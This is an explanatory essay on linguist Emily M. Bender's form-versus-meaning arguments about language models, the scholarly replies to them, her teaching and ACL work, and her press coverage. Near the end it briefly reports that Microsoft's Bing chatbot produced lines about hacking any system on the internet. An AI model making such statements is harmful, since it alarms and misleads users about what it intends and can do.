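# Emily M. Bender's influence on language research and public debate about AI

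## Bender's argument that language models handle only the form of language

Emily M. Bender is an American linguist who argues that the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT work with the form of language and have no access to its meaning. She received her doctorate from Stanford in 2000, with a thesis on when speakers of African American English leave out the verb "to be", and has taught at the University of Washington since 2003. Much of her earlier research focused on hand-built computer grammars. She and her colleagues developed the Grammar Matrix, which gives linguists a starting point for building a precise, machine-readable grammar of a new language. Outside linguistics, she is better known as a critic of AI hype, meaning claims that she thinks overstate what AI systems do.

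Computational linguistics is the study of language with computational methods. Natural language processing (NLP) is the related engineering field, which builds software to transform, analyse or generate human language. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is the main scholarly society for both, and its yearly conference is also called ACL. A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it can produce whole pages by adding one word at a time. Developers usually train the model further to answer requests. Bender's best-known argument concerns the initial training to predict text, and much of the dispute is about whether the argument still applies after the further training.

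### Form, meaning and the octopus

Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, set out the full argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), which won the best theme paper award at the 2020 ACL conference. They were responding to papers and press reports that credited BERT, a Google language model, with "understanding" text. Two earlier studies had given some reason to doubt this. Niven and Kao found that BERT's strong score on a test of argument comprehension fell to chance when they added negated versions of the test items, so that giveaway words no longer indicated the right answer. McCoy and colleagues wrote sentences to defeat shortcuts based on overlapping words, and BERT did worse than chance on them. But the paper's central argument is one of principle and does not depend on test scores.

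The argument rests on three definitions. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth or hands. Communicative intent is what a speaker wants to convey about something outside language, such as a window that someone should open, a bank account or even an imaginary world. Meaning is the relation between form and intent. Bender and Koller write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that e can be used to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

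Listeners work out a speaker's intent through conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across contexts. The relation C ⊆ E × S links each expression e to its conventional meaning s. The speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits the intent i. The listener recovers s from the expression, then infers i using the situation and guesses about the speaker's mind. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that they should put a hand inside their coat.

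Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. Such a system receives expressions without the intents or conventional meanings paired with them, and more text adds only more expressions. They therefore argue that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn ...".

A story about an octopus illustrates the argument. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is very good at detecting statistical patterns but knows no English at first and can never see the islands. After listening for a long time, O can predict B's replies with great accuracy. One day, out of loneliness, O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

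Small talk goes well because its purpose is mostly social, so coherent text is enough. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for B's suggestions. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often answered messages about ropes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well accept the reply, but only because A supplies all of its meaning. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. To help, O would have to connect words with real objects, which it cannot do. A would notice the deception at this point, if A survived.

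Bender and Koller add two narrower cases. In one, a model reads all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, with no compiler and no sample inputs and outputs, and must then run a program. In the other, a model reads English text, separately views unlabelled photographs, and must then say how many dogs in one of them are jumping. They grant that both tests are ridiculous, because the training data don't link code to its output or words to images. They also argue that children do not learn language from form alone. Dutch-speaking children who watched German television did not learn German from it, and English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from recordings.

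The appendix reports two small trials with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In the first, the prompt described Robinson, chased by a bear and carrying only sticks, asking a survivalist what to do. One of the first five continuations recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. Another recommended placing the sticks over one's head, after which "your heart will stop". In the second trial, GPT-2 completed "Three plus five equals" five times. Four continuations gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and one gave no total. The paper concludes that such sums are beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". The remark about any pure LM is a prediction about what models can do, which is a different claim from the thesis about meaning.

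### Stochastic parrots

A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) considered what happens when people read a language model's output. The paper defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine and without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means randomly determined, and parrots mimic speech. The comparison may understate what parrots can do, since a real parrot that hears "cracker" can know what the word refers to, as Mawhorter (2026) points out in *What Kinds of Conversations Can You Have With a Parrot?*, a post critical of AI hype.

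"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that language model output seems meaningful because of how people interpret language. In conversation, people keep track of what they share and form a picture of each other's beliefs and aims. Readers do the same with the writing of absent strangers, building a partial model of the author and using it to interpret the words. They also do this with machine text, although, on the paper's account, nothing behind that text has an intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader. The paper's example is a passage by GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. After a few questions and answers about the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, GPT-3 produced a career history of its leader, with dates and postings, that reads as if someone had researched him. Bender and colleagues call the passage only "seemingly coherent", because they hold that coherence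 is "in the eye of the beholder".

Most of the other risks in the paper do not depend on a theory of meaning. They include the energy and money that training uses, web text that overrepresents dominant views and passes racist and sexist bias on to the models, and datasets too large for anyone to document. The authors also worried that NLP researchers were putting their effort into beating benchmarks that no longer measured understanding.

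### Replies

Researchers were almost evenly divided over the thesis in a 2022 survey. One of the earliest long replies was Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), written with comments from Bender and Koller. Michael stresses that the octopus test is an illustration. Bender had confirmed in the conference chat that whether the octopus could fool A mattered less than what its input lacked. As a claim about behaviour, the thesis then amounts to saying that a form-only system would eventually fail some text-only test, which no list of passed tests can refute. Michael warned sceptics that being ready to dismiss every success can become a "grand excuse".

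The GPT-2 trials have a separate flaw. O's task was to imitate B, which is exactly what O had practised, whereas GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages. Those pages contain jokes, fiction and wrong sums, so a plausible continuation need not be a correct answer. Michael observes that even an atom-for-atom copy of a human would fail a test of factual accuracy if its job were to predict web text.

A deeper objection is that even if meaning is not in the data, it does not follow that nobody can learn it from the data. Statisticians routinely infer variables they never observe. Michael imagines an octopus that has worked out, from text alone, where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of those scales are. When the octopus comes ashore and A demonstrates the ends of each scale, it can immediately use "lavender"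 correctly, though nobody has ever shown it anything lavender. Michael says it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". Bender had granted something close to this in the chat, saying that a "toe hold" plus the structure of language could in principle get a learner a long way.

The Java case shows how small the toehold may be. Code on GitHub contains unit tests, short checks that specify what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller had conceded this but held that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret such tests. Michael replies that the tests are easy to spot from their form. To predict the next symbol after the opening of such a check, a model in effect has to work out what the function returns, which is a piece of Java's meaning by the paper's own definition. This seems to me the most damaging of the replies, because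 it shows that the text itself contains some of the meaning it supposedly lacks.

Michael still accepted much of the original argument. A system that has only observed text may learn correlations but miss their causes, and so make mistakes when circumstances change. Its training also does not distinguish true statements from those that encyclopedias, newspapers or schoolbooks commonly repeat. Loosely saying that a model "understands" obscures both problems.

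In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) take the octopus test to assume that words get their meaning from the things they refer to, and argue that much of meaning does not work that way. "Justice" has no object to point at, and a perpetual motion machine cannot exist, yet both terms have meaning. People know what a postage stamp is without having considered stamps made of clear glass or stamps that exist only online. They know that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Text preserves traces of those relations because people with concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to a result about dynamical systems, that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional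 system from a single measurement followed over time.

The examples about reference only partly rebut Bender and Koller's argument, because they define meaning through communicative intent and expressly allow intents about abstract and hypothetical worlds. The point about method is harder to answer. If meaning lies in how a system's internal states relate to each other, finding out what a model has learned requires examining those states, and training data alone can't rule out meaning a priori. Bender and Koller had already argued that internal representations do capture similarities between words, but that this is a weak reflection of meaning and would not be enough to get a coconut catapult built.

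Some researchers have examined the internal representations of language models. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Abdou and colleagues, who found that a text-only model recovers key parts of the geometry of colour, and by Patel and Pavlick, who found that a few grounded examples let a language model align its structure with that of the real world. The second experiment closely resembles letting the octopus in Bender's thought experiment come ashore and see some of the things described in the messages it intercepted. At a workshop summarised in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), Chris Potts described tests showing that, in several important cases, the causal relations among BERT's internal states mirror those in the material it processes.

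In the cleanest experiment, researchers trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, found a representation of the board in its internal states, and altered that representation. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so the model was using the representation. However, a list of Othello moves fully determines the position on the board, and English text does not determine the state of the world in that way. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, forms internal plans for its later output. Piantadosi and Hill had guessed as much in response to the charge that models produce language without any intent. The finding counts against the claim that models produce text "haphazardly", but Claude had received further training after learning to predict text, so the finding does not show what prediction alone would yield.

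### Predictions and the record

Bender and Koller's thesis about meaning and their forecasts about performance have fared differently. They framed the thesis so that most evidence could not count against it. They wrote that if translation software trained only on unpaired text in two languages ever became as accurate as ordinary translation software, this might mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. By that reasoning, no level of performance would show that a system trained only on form had learned meaning.

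The forecast about arithmetic had no such protection, and it failed almost at once. Michael recounts that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave the paper's prompts to GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 got the sums right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. It was trained only to predict text, so it was a pure language model in the paper's sense.

By late 2026 models were producing new mathematics. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. The organisers set new problems each year, so the models could hardly have recalled the solutions from their training data. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems had solved four of that year's problems, three by AlphaProof and one by AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof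 wrote its proofs in Lean, a program that checks each step mechanically, so their validity did not depend on a generous reader supplying the meaning, as one might for a vague message about a catapult.

A defender of Bender's distinction can answer that a formal proof is valid because of its form, so a system might produce one without understanding what the symbols stand for. This answer is consistent, but anyone who gives it concedes that a system can do research mathematics by handling form alone, whereas the 2020 paper had treated adding three and five as beyond such a system.

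These systems, however, learn from more than form. Developers now train models on images together with text, on human ratings of their answers, and on outcomes that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Bender and Koller said that their argument does not cover systems with training signals beyond form, and that a learner could conceivably get meaning from text combined with grounding data. Running code and learning from the result supplies what the Java example lacked. Ratings are a less clear case, because a rater may prefer an answer for its truth or only for its style. The 2020 thesis could therefore be sound and still leave open what a 2026 model has learned. According to the blog post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the parrot paper, similarly holds that AI systems, as distinct from language models, are not stochastic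 parrots.

### Bender's position in 2026

In the article *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 14 January, Bender (2026) disputes that the term names any coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced it in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender regards it as a marketing term from the start, one that covered diverse problems and set the researchers apart from the rival field of cybernetics. It now covers programs that predict the shape of proteins, play chess, translate, match photographs of faces and generate text. Bender includes LLMs as one kind of machine for generating synthetic media. Bender argues that using a single name for these separate systems, which are "all purpose-built", creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly.

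That is true of much of the list. A chess program, for example, does not fold proteins. But the description fits the leading LLMs of late 2026 poorly, because they write software, translate and prove theorems with the same underlying model.

Bender now also makes a moral argument. People often ask her whether humans are stochastic parrots too, a question Bender (2024) calls dehumanizing. She argues that those who ask it surely perceive their own agency when they speak, yet cast doubt on whether the person in front of them has the same. In a public lecture on 10 February 2026, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, she extended the charge to the research, development and sale of AI, and urged humanities scholars to resist calls to use it in their teaching and scholarship.

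## Students, research habits and the ACL presidency

### The master's program

Bender has directed the University of Washington's professional master's program in computational linguistics since it took its first students in 2005. Bender, Xia and Bansleben explain in *Building a Flexible, Collaborative, Intensive Master's Program in Computational Linguistics* (2008) that they had in mind software professionals who wanted to retrain without spending long out of work. Full-time students finish in twelve months and part-time students in two to three years. They take two courses in linguistics, four in NLP and three electives, then write a thesis or do an internship. The university's *Academic Experience* page gives the same outline today.

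The NLP courses start with surface tasks such as splitting text into words and move on to grammar and meaning. One covers machine learning, and students program many of the standard algorithms themselves. In the last course, the class builds a working system. The 2008 class was developing a chatbot for the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human.

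The program enrolled 23 students in its first year and had 44 graduates by 2011, when it applied to change its degree from a Master of Arts to a Master of Science. Some employers were throwing out applications from people with an arts degree without reading them, according to the University of Washington's *Moderate Degree Change Proposal Checklist*. In 2015–16 the university had 57 master's students in the subject and awarded 19 degrees. In June 2026, 35 students graduated, according to the university's *Recent News* page.

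Between 75 and 100 per cent of early graduates found jobs in each year from 2006–07 to 2009–10, not counting those who already had jobs or went on to a doctorate. Employers included Microsoft, Google and Cisco, so some graduates joined companies whose claims about AI Bender now criticises. Bender says on the University of Washington's *Master of Science in Computational Linguistics* page that the program trains students so that they "can help steer the development of technology away from harm", but the hiring figures don't measure whether they do.

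In 2016 Lesley Carmichael, a member of the program's advisory board, proposed that the curriculum cover ethics, and Bender first taught a seminar called Ethics in NLP in early 2017. She has taught it about every two years since, recently under the title Societal Impacts of Language Technology. Students discuss which ethical problems are specific to language technology and what developers can do about them. In *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, slides for a 2024 talk, Bender writes that the date was "not coincidental". In 2016 she was asking herself how to do something meaningful with her expertise, and she calls the result an explicitly political activity.

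### Doctoral students, co-authors and a critic

Bender's *Curriculum Vitae* of January 2025 lists twelve completed doctorates that she chaired or co-chaired, along with 25 master's theses. Most of the twelve doctoral students published with her on computer grammars or on tools for documenting endangered languages. Six of her seven co-authors on a 2022 article about twenty years of the Grammar Matrix had been her doctoral or master's students. Judged by the students she supervised, her main legacy is in grammar engineering, and only a small part of it concerns AI hype.

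Angelina McMillan-Major was Bender's doctoral student when they wrote the stochastic parrots paper with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and she finished her doctorate in 2023. Mitchell was one of the master's program's earliest graduates. She completed her thesis in October 2008, with Bender on the reading committee, and later worked at Google. According to Bender, the paper began in 2020 as a private conversation with Gebru on Twitter.

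Julian Michael, who published a critique of the octopus argument in 2020, received his doctorate in computer science from the same university in 2023. Bender sat on his reading committee too. Appearing on her list of students therefore shows that someone had contact with her, but it is weak evidence that they agreed with her.

### Naming languages and documenting data

Bender recalls that when reviewing NLP papers, she often thought, "These people don't know the first thing about how language works!" She has promoted several research habits to try to fix this.

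The best known of the research habits Bender has promoted is the Bender Rule, under which researchers name the language they studied. Researchers often presented a method as working on language in general when they had tested it only on English. English words change their endings very little, and English writing puts spaces between words. A method that relies on either fact may fail on Turkish, which uses one word where English uses several, or on Thai, which is normally written without spaces between words. Writing "English" in the abstract adds one word and warns the reader that the result may not carry over to other languages.

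Bender examined claims of "language independence" in a 2011 article. At the 2019 conference of the ACL's North American chapter, she asked presenters "What language was this on?" and, by her own account, made a pest of herself. She published an essay on the rule the same year. The submission form in the ACL's shared reviewing system now has a field for the languages studied, which is some sign of uptake but does not show that Bender's campaign produced the change.

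Data statements apply the same idea to datasets. Bender and Batya Friedman, who works on designing technology around the values of the people it affects, proposed them in 2018. A data statement records why someone collected the data, which variety of a language it contains, who the speakers and annotators were, and the situation in which people spoke or wrote. Suppose a company wants to caption public meetings in Atlanta and finds a large set of recordings labelled "English". A data statement might show that the speakers were all Californian students reading aloud. The company could then anticipate trouble with other accents and spontaneous speech before anyone relied on the captions. Bender cites research showing that speech systems built for prestige varieties work less well for stigmatised ones.

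Students and colleagues carried this practice further. McMillan-Major was lead author of a 2021 paper on reusable documentation templates, which used the model-sharing company Hugging Face as one of its two cases. In 2024 she wrote with Bender and Friedman about turning data statements into a community practice. These papers promote the practice but do not count how many datasets carry a statement. Gebru and colleagues also share the credit, because they proposed a similar document, the datasheet, the same year that Bender and Friedman proposed data statements.

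Bender also wrote two short textbooks for people who build language software but have no training in linguistics. Each sets out 100 essential points. The first (2013) covers morphology (the structure of words) and syntax. The second (2019), written with Alex Lascarides, covers semantics and pragmatics, which deal with what sentences mean and how people use them in context.

### Offices in the ACL

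Bender had held ACL posts for years before becoming president. She chaired the board of the North American chapter in 2016 and 2017 and co-chaired the ACL's Professional Conduct Committee from 2017 to 2021. She helped organise a 2017 workshop on ethics in NLP, was area chair for the subject at the 2020 conference, and co-chaired the ethics committee of the North American chapter's 2021 conference. She was thus one of many people who helped make ethics a regular part of ACL conferences. She dates work on ethics in NLP back at least to a 2011 article by Karën Fort and colleagues about crowd workers.

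ACL members then elected her to the executive board, where she was vice-president-elect in 2022, vice-president in 2023, president in 2024 and past president in 2025. The president leads the board but does not choose the field's research topics. Reviewers and programme chairs select the conference papers, and the board sets policy together. Early in 2024, for instance, the board dropped a rule that had stopped authors from posting papers under their own names during review. Presidents give their own views in the presidential address, which does not commit the society to any position.

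### "ACL Is Not an AI Conference"

Bender gave her address, *ACL Is Not an AI Conference*, in Bangkok on 14 August 2024. Her slides contrast two sets of research questions (Bender, 2024). In computational linguistics and NLP, the questions are how languages resemble and differ from each other, how to build and evaluate technology for tasks such as transcription and translation, how well different machine learning techniques work for those tasks, and how language technology interacts with existing systems of power. In AI, "as a research & commercial field", they are how to build thinking machines that match or surpass human reasoning, and how to automate the scientific method, painting and writing.

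She also attributed three beliefs to the field of AI: that humanity will merge with machines, that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and that "synthetic text extruding machines", her name for LLMs, can replace teachers, doctors and lawyers. Her complaints about the field included money from billionaires, the racist history of the idea of intelligence, and the influence of what Gebru and Émile Torres call TESCREAL, a group of futurist ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism. She said that she did not mean machine learning by "AI", and she called machine learning useful. She argued that language processing may be a prerequisite for AI, but that AI is not its only goal.

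In the practical part of the address, Bender argued that researchers who set out to prove that a machine is intelligent tend to do bad science. She said they misuse benchmarks, exploit workers, and train on datasets so large that nobody can be sure which test questions the model has already seen. Reviewers demand comparisons with the most powerful commercial models, although outsiders can't inspect how companies built them. She recommended mostly ordinary good practice: narrow claims, fair baselines, tests on data held back from training, and close study of errors. The master's program was already teaching baselines and held-back test data in 2011, when the university called them current norms of the field.

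Bender said the AI focus had also damaged reviewing. Reviewers dismissed papers as uninteresting for not using LLMs, for not using the largest ones, for studying one language in detail, or for making only carefully limited claims.

She then listed eight papers from the 2024 conference that had "nothing to do with 'AI'". Three were about Thai, the language of the host country. One annotated the words that link clauses, one worked out what pronouns refer to (including ones that speakers leave out), and one used a computer grammar to analyse strings of verbs. A fourth paper presented a glossary and a translator for Zarma, a language of Niger, along with a set of Zarma sentences matched to French ones. A fifth adapted speech recognition to Mvskoke, a language of the Muscogee and Seminole peoples. Wav2Gloss turned recordings into the word-by-word notes that field linguists make. DIALECTBENCH tested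 NLP systems on dialects, and PyFoma was a software tool for finite-state machines, which can model how words are built.

Two of the eight papers came from Bender's university. Vipasha Bansal, her doctoral student, wrote the paper on Thai verbs, and Gina-Anne Levow, who teaches on the master's program, co-wrote the one on Mvskoke. Four of the eight appeared in the student research workshop, and only two were long papers at the main conference. This might mean that it is hard to get such work into the main conference, or that Bender wanted to draw attention to students.

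### Goldberg's reply

Yoav Goldberg, an NLP researcher at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, replied the same day in *ACL is not an AI Conference (?)* (Goldberg, 2024). He agreed that ACL is not an AI conference. He had entered the field to build programs that work with human language, not out of interest in AI, and he accepted Bender's list of good practices as sound science in general. But he thought she was wrong to call ACL a computational linguistics conference. In his view, ACL is for NLP and almost never accepts work that studies language itself, and people who do such work are better served by a smaller society.

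His main charge was that Bender had attacked a straw man. He argued that she used "AI" to mean the version promoted by billionaires and people who predict doom, whereas academic AI researchers mostly work on other things. By her definition, he wrote, even the leading machine learning conferences would not count as AI conferences. He also suspected that the eight papers' real common feature was a lack of LLMs or of machine learning.

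The straw-man charge is largely right about the list of beliefs, which some company leaders hold but Bender attributed to a whole research field. The guess about machine learning is wrong, because the Mvskoke paper is about retraining speech recognition models. The guess about LLMs is harder to rule out, because Bender gave no example of a good paper that used one.

Goldberg also defended the study of reasoning as part of the study of language. He admitted that his first reaction to the trend had been that "this is not about language anymore". He changed his mind because people reason in language, and because working out a speaker's communicative intent, a term Bender likes, itself takes reasoning. Later results support his view. The models that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 mathematics olympiad worked through their proofs in ordinary language, so it would be odd for a conference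 on language processing to treat how they did it as outside its field.

Goldberg answered that using larger datasets plainly helps, and that researchers should build better tools for inspecting the data instead of objecting to its size. He also held that leaving out the strongest system because it is closed can be worse than including it, since readers need to know whether a new method beats what is already available. But like Bender, he objected to reviewers who demand this comparison when it has no bearing on a paper's argument. The two disagree less on this than their tone suggests. Researchers who recommend a translation method to users should compare it with the best commercial system. But when they are studying why a method works, a score from a model with secret training data explains very little, which was Bender's complaint.

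Goldberg ended with a list of maxims, the last of which was "Activism leads to bad science." Bender believes all scholarship is political, including scholarship that claims not to be.

### The ChangeLing Lab's reply

A second reply, *Is ACL an AI (or NLP or CL) Conference?*, came from a computational linguist at the ChangeLing Lab, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University. The lab's head, David Mortensen, co-authored Wav2Gloss, one of Bender's eight examples. The post rejects both Bender's boundary and Goldberg's. It argues that linguistics, NLP and machine learning all belong at ACL and that each is poorer without the others. It also proposes renaming the society the Association for Computing and Language, which would keep the initials.

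The post calls AI a marketing term that has been applied to everything from expert systems to the kind of hand-built grammar Bender is known for, so it makes no sense to say that a conference is or isn't about AI. Bender has since called AI a marketing term too, but she can still say that the term may stand for a real agenda, backed by money and reviewers, and that she was objecting to that agenda. The post's other reading is that she meant machine learning, which conflicts with her slides and with her own master's program, where a machine learning course has been required since the program opened.

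The ChangeLing author partly confirms Bender's account of reviewing. One reviewer gave the author's linguistics paper a very low score because its machine learning techniques were well known, overlooking that they had settled a question about the languages. Another attacked it for ignoring linguistic theory. A more senior reviewer then gave a balanced assessment, which the author says happens in many such cases. This is one person's experience, but it comes from someone who disagreed with the speech, and it suggests that the problem is real and that the review system sometimes corrects it.

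### Opinion in the field before and after

The NLP Community Metasurvey measured opinion on Bender's underlying thesis in mid-2022, two years before the address. Julian Michael and colleagues put disputed statements to 480 people, most of them active NLP researchers. Fifty-one per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. For models that also learn from other data, such as images, 67 per cent agreed, which fits Bender and Koller's view that grounding matters. The survey can't show how many of the sceptics Bender had persuaded. It also predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

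In July 2026, Phil Resnik, a computational linguist at the University of Maryland, raised worries like those in the address in a keynote at the ACL's annual meeting, where he said the field was suffering a "success catastrophe". In his summary, reprinted in Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote* (2026), he argues that new methods have crowded out older knowledge, that researchers treat language as an interface to AI systems and neglect it as a subject, and that preparing young people for industry jobs has overtaken adding to knowledge. He says peer review is overwhelmed by submissions whose message is "let me demonstrate my skills to use LLMs and move a score". If the ACL gives up studying language for its own sake, he warns, it will become one more machine learning conference.

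Bender had made much the same complaint about reviewing and had defended much the same core subject. But Resnik's summary does not mention her, and he had reasons of his own. About thirty years earlier, he had co-edited *The Balancing Act*, a book on combining symbolic and statistical methods. He also accepts that LLMs are now "inextricably a part of what we do", but he objects to a field that does nothing else. The keynote shows that concern about the field's direction extends beyond Bender's circle, but it is not evidence that she caused that concern.

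A short paper at the same conference does draw on her openly. In *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, Steven Bird (2026), a researcher at Charles Darwin University in Australia, cites the octopus paper, the parrots paper and Bender's later work, and thanks her for detailed comments. Bird argues that LLMs are worsening an ecological crisis, a crisis of meaning and the loss of the world's languages, and that each feeds the others. Bender had cited Bird's work with Indigenous language communities in her 2024 address, so the influence probably runs both ways.

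Bird wants the ACL to act collectively. He argues that most people do what their group expects and few will defy their colleagues on principle, so a profession has to change its shared norms to change its members' conduct. He proposes that the ACL write calls for papers that put human language at the centre, give critical research its own track and reviewers, issue public statements on the harms of LLMs, and guard against corporate influence. He also asks why the conference lets Meta sponsor it. His argument about conflicts of interest is stronger than his argument about costs and benefits, because company researchers both submit work to the conference and help run it. When weighing costs and benefits, he lists harms at length but dismisses the promised gains for poverty and education as "imaginary" in a single sentence.

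## How the argument reached journalists and the public

### A source whom reporters call

Bender's work first reached the newspapers because of the corporate influence over research that worries Bird. Several co-authors of the parrots paper worked at Google. The company approved the paper, then withdrew its approval and told them to remove their names. Timnit Gebru refused and lost her job in December 2020, though Google said it had accepted her resignation. Margaret Mitchell, who signed the paper "Shmargaret Shmitchell", lost her job in February 2021. Both told the press they saw this as retaliation. The affair confirmed Bender as the "go-to linguist in arguing against AI boosterism", as Elizabeth Weil wrote in *You Are Not a Parrot* (2023), a profile for New York Magazine.

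Bender's curriculum vitae from January 2025 lists her appearances in newspapers, magazines and news sites, including 7 for 2019, 9 for 2020, 19 for 2021, 31 for 2022, 74 for 2023 and 33 for 2024. News events account for some of the growth. Three of the nine articles from 2020 are about Gebru's departure, and five articles appeared within five days in June 2022, after a Google engineer said that the company's chatbot was sentient. The biggest increase followed the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, but reporters already knew to contact her, since 60 of the entries from 2019 onwards predate the release.

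The fall in 2024 may partly reflect incomplete records. Bender's *Media* page, a longer list that runs to July 2026, includes articles from 2024 that the CV omits, and she describes even that page as exhaustive only through November 2020. A count of her appearances also can't show whether her share of AI coverage rose, because newspapers published far more about AI in 2023 than in 2019. An appearance doesn't mean that the reporter accepted her argument, either. Bender is in *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary from Focus Films, but she warns visitors to her list of appearances that the film "is terrible".

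### The New York Times Magazine exchange

On April 15, 2022, The New York Times Magazine published "A.I. Is Mastering Language. Should We Trust What It Says?" by the science writer Steven Johnson. Bender lists the article among her appearances. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) wrote on his technology blog that it looked closely at GPT-3, and discussed it alongside news that language models were beating human scores on tests of English. In a Spanish summary of the article, Samuel Carmona (2023) credits GPT-3 with great skill in language but only an "illusion of cognition".

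Two days after the article appeared, Bender replied on her blog with "On NYT Magazine on AI: Resist the Urge to be Impressed". Johnson's headline presents the mastery of language as settled and leaves only trust in question, but Bender disputes that mastery. If coherence is in the eye of the beholder, as the parrots paper holds, even a striking sample of fluent text is poor evidence of understanding.

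Bender gave reporters more specific advice in a thread on another article, which she said began and ended with unsubstantiated marketing claims. She told journalists to be very sceptical of everything that people working on AI claim, and not to be swayed by their computing power or advanced mathematics. She objected to "both-sides" reporting on existential risk. She also put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a machine understands, and wanted peer reviewers to examine the evidence before reporters repeat the claim.

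This is good advice for covering a product demonstration that nobody outside the company can repeat, but it helps less when outsiders can check the result themselves. A reporter covering a computer-checked proof can know that the theorem holds without waiting for peer review, and will get the story wrong if they resist being impressed by it.

### The parrot in print

Weil's profile, published in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, retold the octopus story in a shorter form for a general audience. Bender and Koller have separate episodes about a coconut catapult and an angry bear. Weil merges them, so the octopus fails because it can't suggest building a catapult to use against the bear. She also attributes the failure to the octopus's lack of "referents", the things words stand for, and leaves out Bender and Koller's term "communicative intent". Her explanation is easier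 to follow, but also more open to Piantadosi and Hill's objection about words like "justice".

In the profile, Weil presents the opposing view through Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford whom she calls Bender's "current nemesis". Manning holds that a word's meaning is a description of the contexts in which it appears, which a language model can learn from text. He and Bender had argued on a conference panel in July 2022 about this and about how children learn language. Bender said children learn it in their relationships with caregivers, and Manning said that much of their learning is self-supervised, as in an LLM. Weil writes that until recently philosophers and linguists shared Bender's view that meaning needs referents. That is wrong, because philosophers had defended conceptual role theories for decades. Weil also points out that Manning is a partner in a venture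 fund that invests in AI. Readers should know this, but it doesn't affect whether his theory of meaning is correct.

By then the label "stochastic parrot" had spread beyond its authors' control. Four days after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Bender told Weil that people who say this want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they devalue themselves to match. Members of the American Dialect Society, a group of language scholars, chose "stochastic parrot" as the AI-related word of the year for 2023. In early 2025, the Computer History Museum and the magazine IEEE Spectrum held a public debate between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author of a 2023 paper that claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model. The museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* describes the debate, in which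 one side was named after the phrase. Teachers also took up the metaphor, and the journal interview *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025) discusses its effect on popular and educational discussion.

The description of language models as "stochastic parrots" became less precise as it spread. Bender told a radio audience in December 2024 that the phrase was meant to "make vivid" the idea that these systems don't understand, according to WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*. But the headlines on interviews with her went further. La Repubblica's headline in March 2023 was "ChatGPT? It's only a parrot", in Italian, and Le Monde's in 2024 described chatbots that "repeat without understanding". The 2021 paper describes a system that stitches together new sequences rather than repeating old ones. In July 2025 the Swiss broadcaster RTS broadened the claim from language models to "AI" and put it in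 quotation marks beside Bender's name.

TIME put Bender on its first TIME100 AI list in September 2023. The list honours people "advancing major conversations" about how AI is changing the world, according to *Emily M. Bender*, a biography published by EPIC, an American privacy organisation. Business Insider also named her among its top people in AI that year. These editors' choices are good evidence that journalists considered her prominent, but they don't show how many readers she persuaded. TIME's profile also shows how a short quotation can weaken an argument. In a line reproduced on The AI Con's *News* page, Bender says that nobody can expect a machine learning system to "learn stuff that's not in its training data" without "expecting magic". Taken literally, this can't be right, since the purpose of machine learning is to handle cases that were not in the training data.

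### Advice on wording

In the same month as Weil's profile, the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose published a conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had produced lines about hacking any system on the internet. Bender told Weil that people could respond either by treating the chatbot as an agent with ill will or by asking why its makers had built something that encourages people to see an agent there.

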